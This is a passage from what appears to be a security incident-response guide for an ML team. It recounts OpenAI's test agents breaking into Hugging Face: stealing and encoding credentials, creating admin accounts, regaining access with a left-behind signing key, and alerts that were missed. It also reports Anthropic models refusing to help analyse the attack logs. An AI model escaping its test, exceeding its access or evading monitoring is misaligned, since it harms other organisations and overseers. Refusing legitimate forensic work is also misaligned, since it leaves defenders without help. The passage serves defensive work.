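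Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they started with the agents' own logs, retrieved from an outside machine the agents used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's logs from its data-processing machines and public interface. A victim can't count on an intruder to leave such records. Anzenna notes that 4,914 of the actions took place before the agents touched Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's own logs could not have contained them.

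*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and the investigators had to find the successful ones among them. They used language models to do in hours what would usually take days. Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. The example team could also prepare an open-weight model to run itself, but its only GPU server might be the compromised machine, so its plan includes renting another.

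The agents had compressed and scrambled much of the data they took. A plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found in the first search, many stolen ones would still have worked. A team should therefore replace every credential that a compromised machine could read, even if it doesn't appear in the logs.

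Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and rebuilt the compromised machines. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because the agents had left test code everywhere, and investigators couldn't tell it from real malware. The only customer content Hugging Face found the agents had accessed was five datasets connected with the test. noze adds that network records ruled out bulk copying of one internal database, and that Hugging Face's published packages and container images still matched their expected hashes. However, OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

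### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI gives the details in its technical report. On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to the test, and the staff on duty advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package server, and they rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

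Responders found the source of the activity on 27 June but mistakenly treated it as harmless because they had identified it. Although a training job is a natural explanation for a strange log entry, it can run malicious code as easily as any other program.

The third alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. During that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool. Neither company's logs alone had revealed the connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had seen the address of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

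When the system that monitors its models' reasoning and actions raises a serious alert, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a rule like this had been in force on 19 July, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but this is a judgement made in hindsight.

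The example team has adopted the 30-minute rule. Its jobs save a checkpoint every four hours, so stopping one for a false alarm wastes only 32 GPU-hours at most. The person on duty can stop a job without anyone's permission.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

An insider may not need to break in. In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, TikTok's owner ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Many other details of the incident are uncertain.

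| Detail | Status |
|---|---|
| An intern deliberately disrupted training | ByteDance says so; the intern reportedly denied it and blamed someone else |
| The sabotage affected over 8,000 GPUs and cost more than $10 million | Disputed. The claim spread online, and ByteDance called it a serious exaggeration |
| It harmed commercial products or ByteDance's large language models | ByteDance denies this |
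| It went on for about two months | Unconfirmed claim in anonymous posts |
| The intern put malicious code into checkpoints | Reported online and repeated by a PyTorch developer; ByteDance doesn't seem to have published a technical account |

ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, which is much less than the rumoured loss.

Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognise because research experiments often fail for ordinary reasons. If a model stops improving, the researchers usually suspect a bug or a bad setting, and may spend weeks looking for it. A record of each run makes the search much shorter, because the example team can compare the failed run's code, container image, data list and starting checkpoint with those of the last good run. If the starting checkpoint's hash doesn't match the control service's record, the team can use the storage log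 to find the identity that replaced it.

The team's permissions would also have made the alleged method harder. Its developers can't write to the checkpoint bucket, and its checkpoints contain no code. An insider would have to change the training script or the data instead, and a second person reviews both.

### What a review can miss

A dishonest developer can do a lot of harm without any unusual activity. Someone who works with `base-7b` reads its files several times a week, and one more read looks the same in the log whether the developer is testing the model or copying it to a USB drive. Alerts based on a person's usual activity are therefore least effective against people who routinely use the files they want to steal.

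The storage log also doesn't record what happens to a file after it leaves storage. After delivering `team-7b`, the team can't see how many copies the customer makes or who receives them. The same is true of training data that a developer has legitimately downloaded to a laptop.

Some events never reach a log because nobody turned on the right setting, the machine crashed before sending its entries, or an intruder switched logging off. An empty search result therefore applies only to the systems and dates that the log covers, and the team states those limits in its incident reports. For example, it writes "The storage log shows no unexpected reads between 7 and 10 December", which someone can check, instead of "nobody took the weights", which may be false.

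### Tracing a malicious library or model

When a component proves malicious, the team has to find out where it went and what it could reach. The work has five steps, though some of them overlap:

1. Find every machine that installed or loaded the component.
2. Isolate those machines from the network, but keep their disks as evidence.
3. Replace credentials from a machine that never had the component.
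4. Decide which checkpoints and released models to distrust.
5. Rebuild the machines from a known state.

To trace a compromised library, the team starts with the lock file's history, which shows when the bad version was added. Its other records then link that lock file to a container image, and the image to the jobs that used it. On laptops, the team searches for the package's files. Running `pip list` on a suspect machine is unsafe because it starts Python, and some malicious packages run whenever Python starts.

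For a model, investigators start by looking up the file's hash in the import log. If the file contained malicious code, every machine that loaded it is suspect. If it was a safetensors file with a backdoor in the weights, the machines are probably fine, but every model trained from it is suspect. The training records and bills of materials identify those models.

The team replaces administrator credentials first, because an intruder who still holds one can read or create new keys. It revokes all the old credentials at once to avoid the trouble that Trivy's maintainers had when they didn't. It then looks for accounts and keys that the intruder may have added. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the company's agents had created.

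Rebuilding a machine doesn't keep an attacker out if the old keys still work. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole a key that the package server used to sign login tokens. Six days later, other agents found a copy that the first ones had left in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the responses that worked at Hugging Face.

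Checkpoints are also easy to overlook. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the affected family of models by 23 July, then found another checkpoint still in use on 29 July. A list of every checkpoint and its location would have made the remaining checkpoint easier to find.

### A bad release reaches the team

At 09:00 on Thursday 10 December 2026, a developer reads that PyPI has removed version 2.4.1 of `runmeter`, an invented library that records GPU use. The release copied credentials and other data from any process that imported it. It had been on PyPI since 27 November, so it passed the team's seven-day delay and entered the lock file in the update of Monday 7 December.

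None of the team's alerts had gone off. The malicious code had sent the data it found, in small amounts, to the experiment tracker's address, which the GPU server is allowed to contact. The data went into another customer's project there.

The person on duty stops the training job at 09:05 and disconnects the GPU server. Another developer searches the lock file's history:

```
git log --oneline -S'runmeter-2.4.1' -- uv.lock
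```

This lists the commits that added or removed the release, and there is only one, from Monday. On each laptop, a developer looks for the installed package without starting Python:

```
find / -name "runmeter-2.4.1.dist-info" 2>/dev/null
```

By 11:00 the team knows where the package has been:

| Machine | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPU server | `run-0420` had used the new image since Monday at 14:00 | Isolate and rebuild |
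| Build system | Tested the image on Monday, without storage keys | Rebuild and replace its credentials |
| Five laptops | The package is on the disk | Isolate, reinstall and replace all credentials |
| One laptop | The package isn't on the disk, but the network log shows a download | Treat like the other five |
| Six laptops | No trace on the disk or in the network log | Keep in use, but replace any shared credentials |
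| Control service | Uses a separate image without `runmeter` | Keep in use |

The sixth laptop shows why one kind of evidence isn't enough. Its owner installed the package on Tuesday and deleted the whole environment on Wednesday, but the code had already run. The result for the control service matters most, because the rest of the investigation depends on that service's records.

An administrator uses a newly installed laptop to revoke the old credentials and issue new ones. The storage credential on the GPU server worked only from the team's network and for an hour at a time, so an outsider couldn't have used it. The six affected laptops held credentials more useful to an attacker, including login keys and tokens for the code repository. The team searches its logs for everything those credentials did after Monday morning and finds no unfamiliar addresses, new accounts or unexplained commits.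 Sigstore's public log also contains no unexpected signatures under the build system's identity.

The team then examines the checkpoints. The job saved one at 14:00 on Monday, just before the switch to the new image, and 16 more by Thursday morning. The control service recorded a hash of each. For the 16 later checkpoints, a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the job saved it, because the malicious code was running inside that job and could have altered the weights before saving them.

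No behavioural test can rule out a backdoor, so the team distrusts all 16 checkpoints. Going back to Monday's checkpoint means losing 67 hours of training on eight GPUs, or 536 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour that is about $1,600, probably less than the cost of a serious attempt to show that the 16 checkpoints are clean. The team keeps them as evidence in a locked folder that no job can load from.

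For the rebuild, a developer reinstalls the GPU server's operating system and goes back to the container image from 23 November, whose hash is on record. The control service verifies the hash of Monday's checkpoint before the job resumes. The team removes `runmeter` from the project, since recording GPU use isn't worth another dependency.

The malicious code could read customers' support tickets, which were part of the training data. The network log shows that the server sent 150 MB to the tracker's address in those 67 hours, about 10 MB more than normal. The 14 GB of weights can't have left by that route, but the extra 10 MB could hold about 5,000 tickets of 2 kB each. The log doesn't record what the traffic contained, so the team has to tell its customers that it can't rule out a leak.
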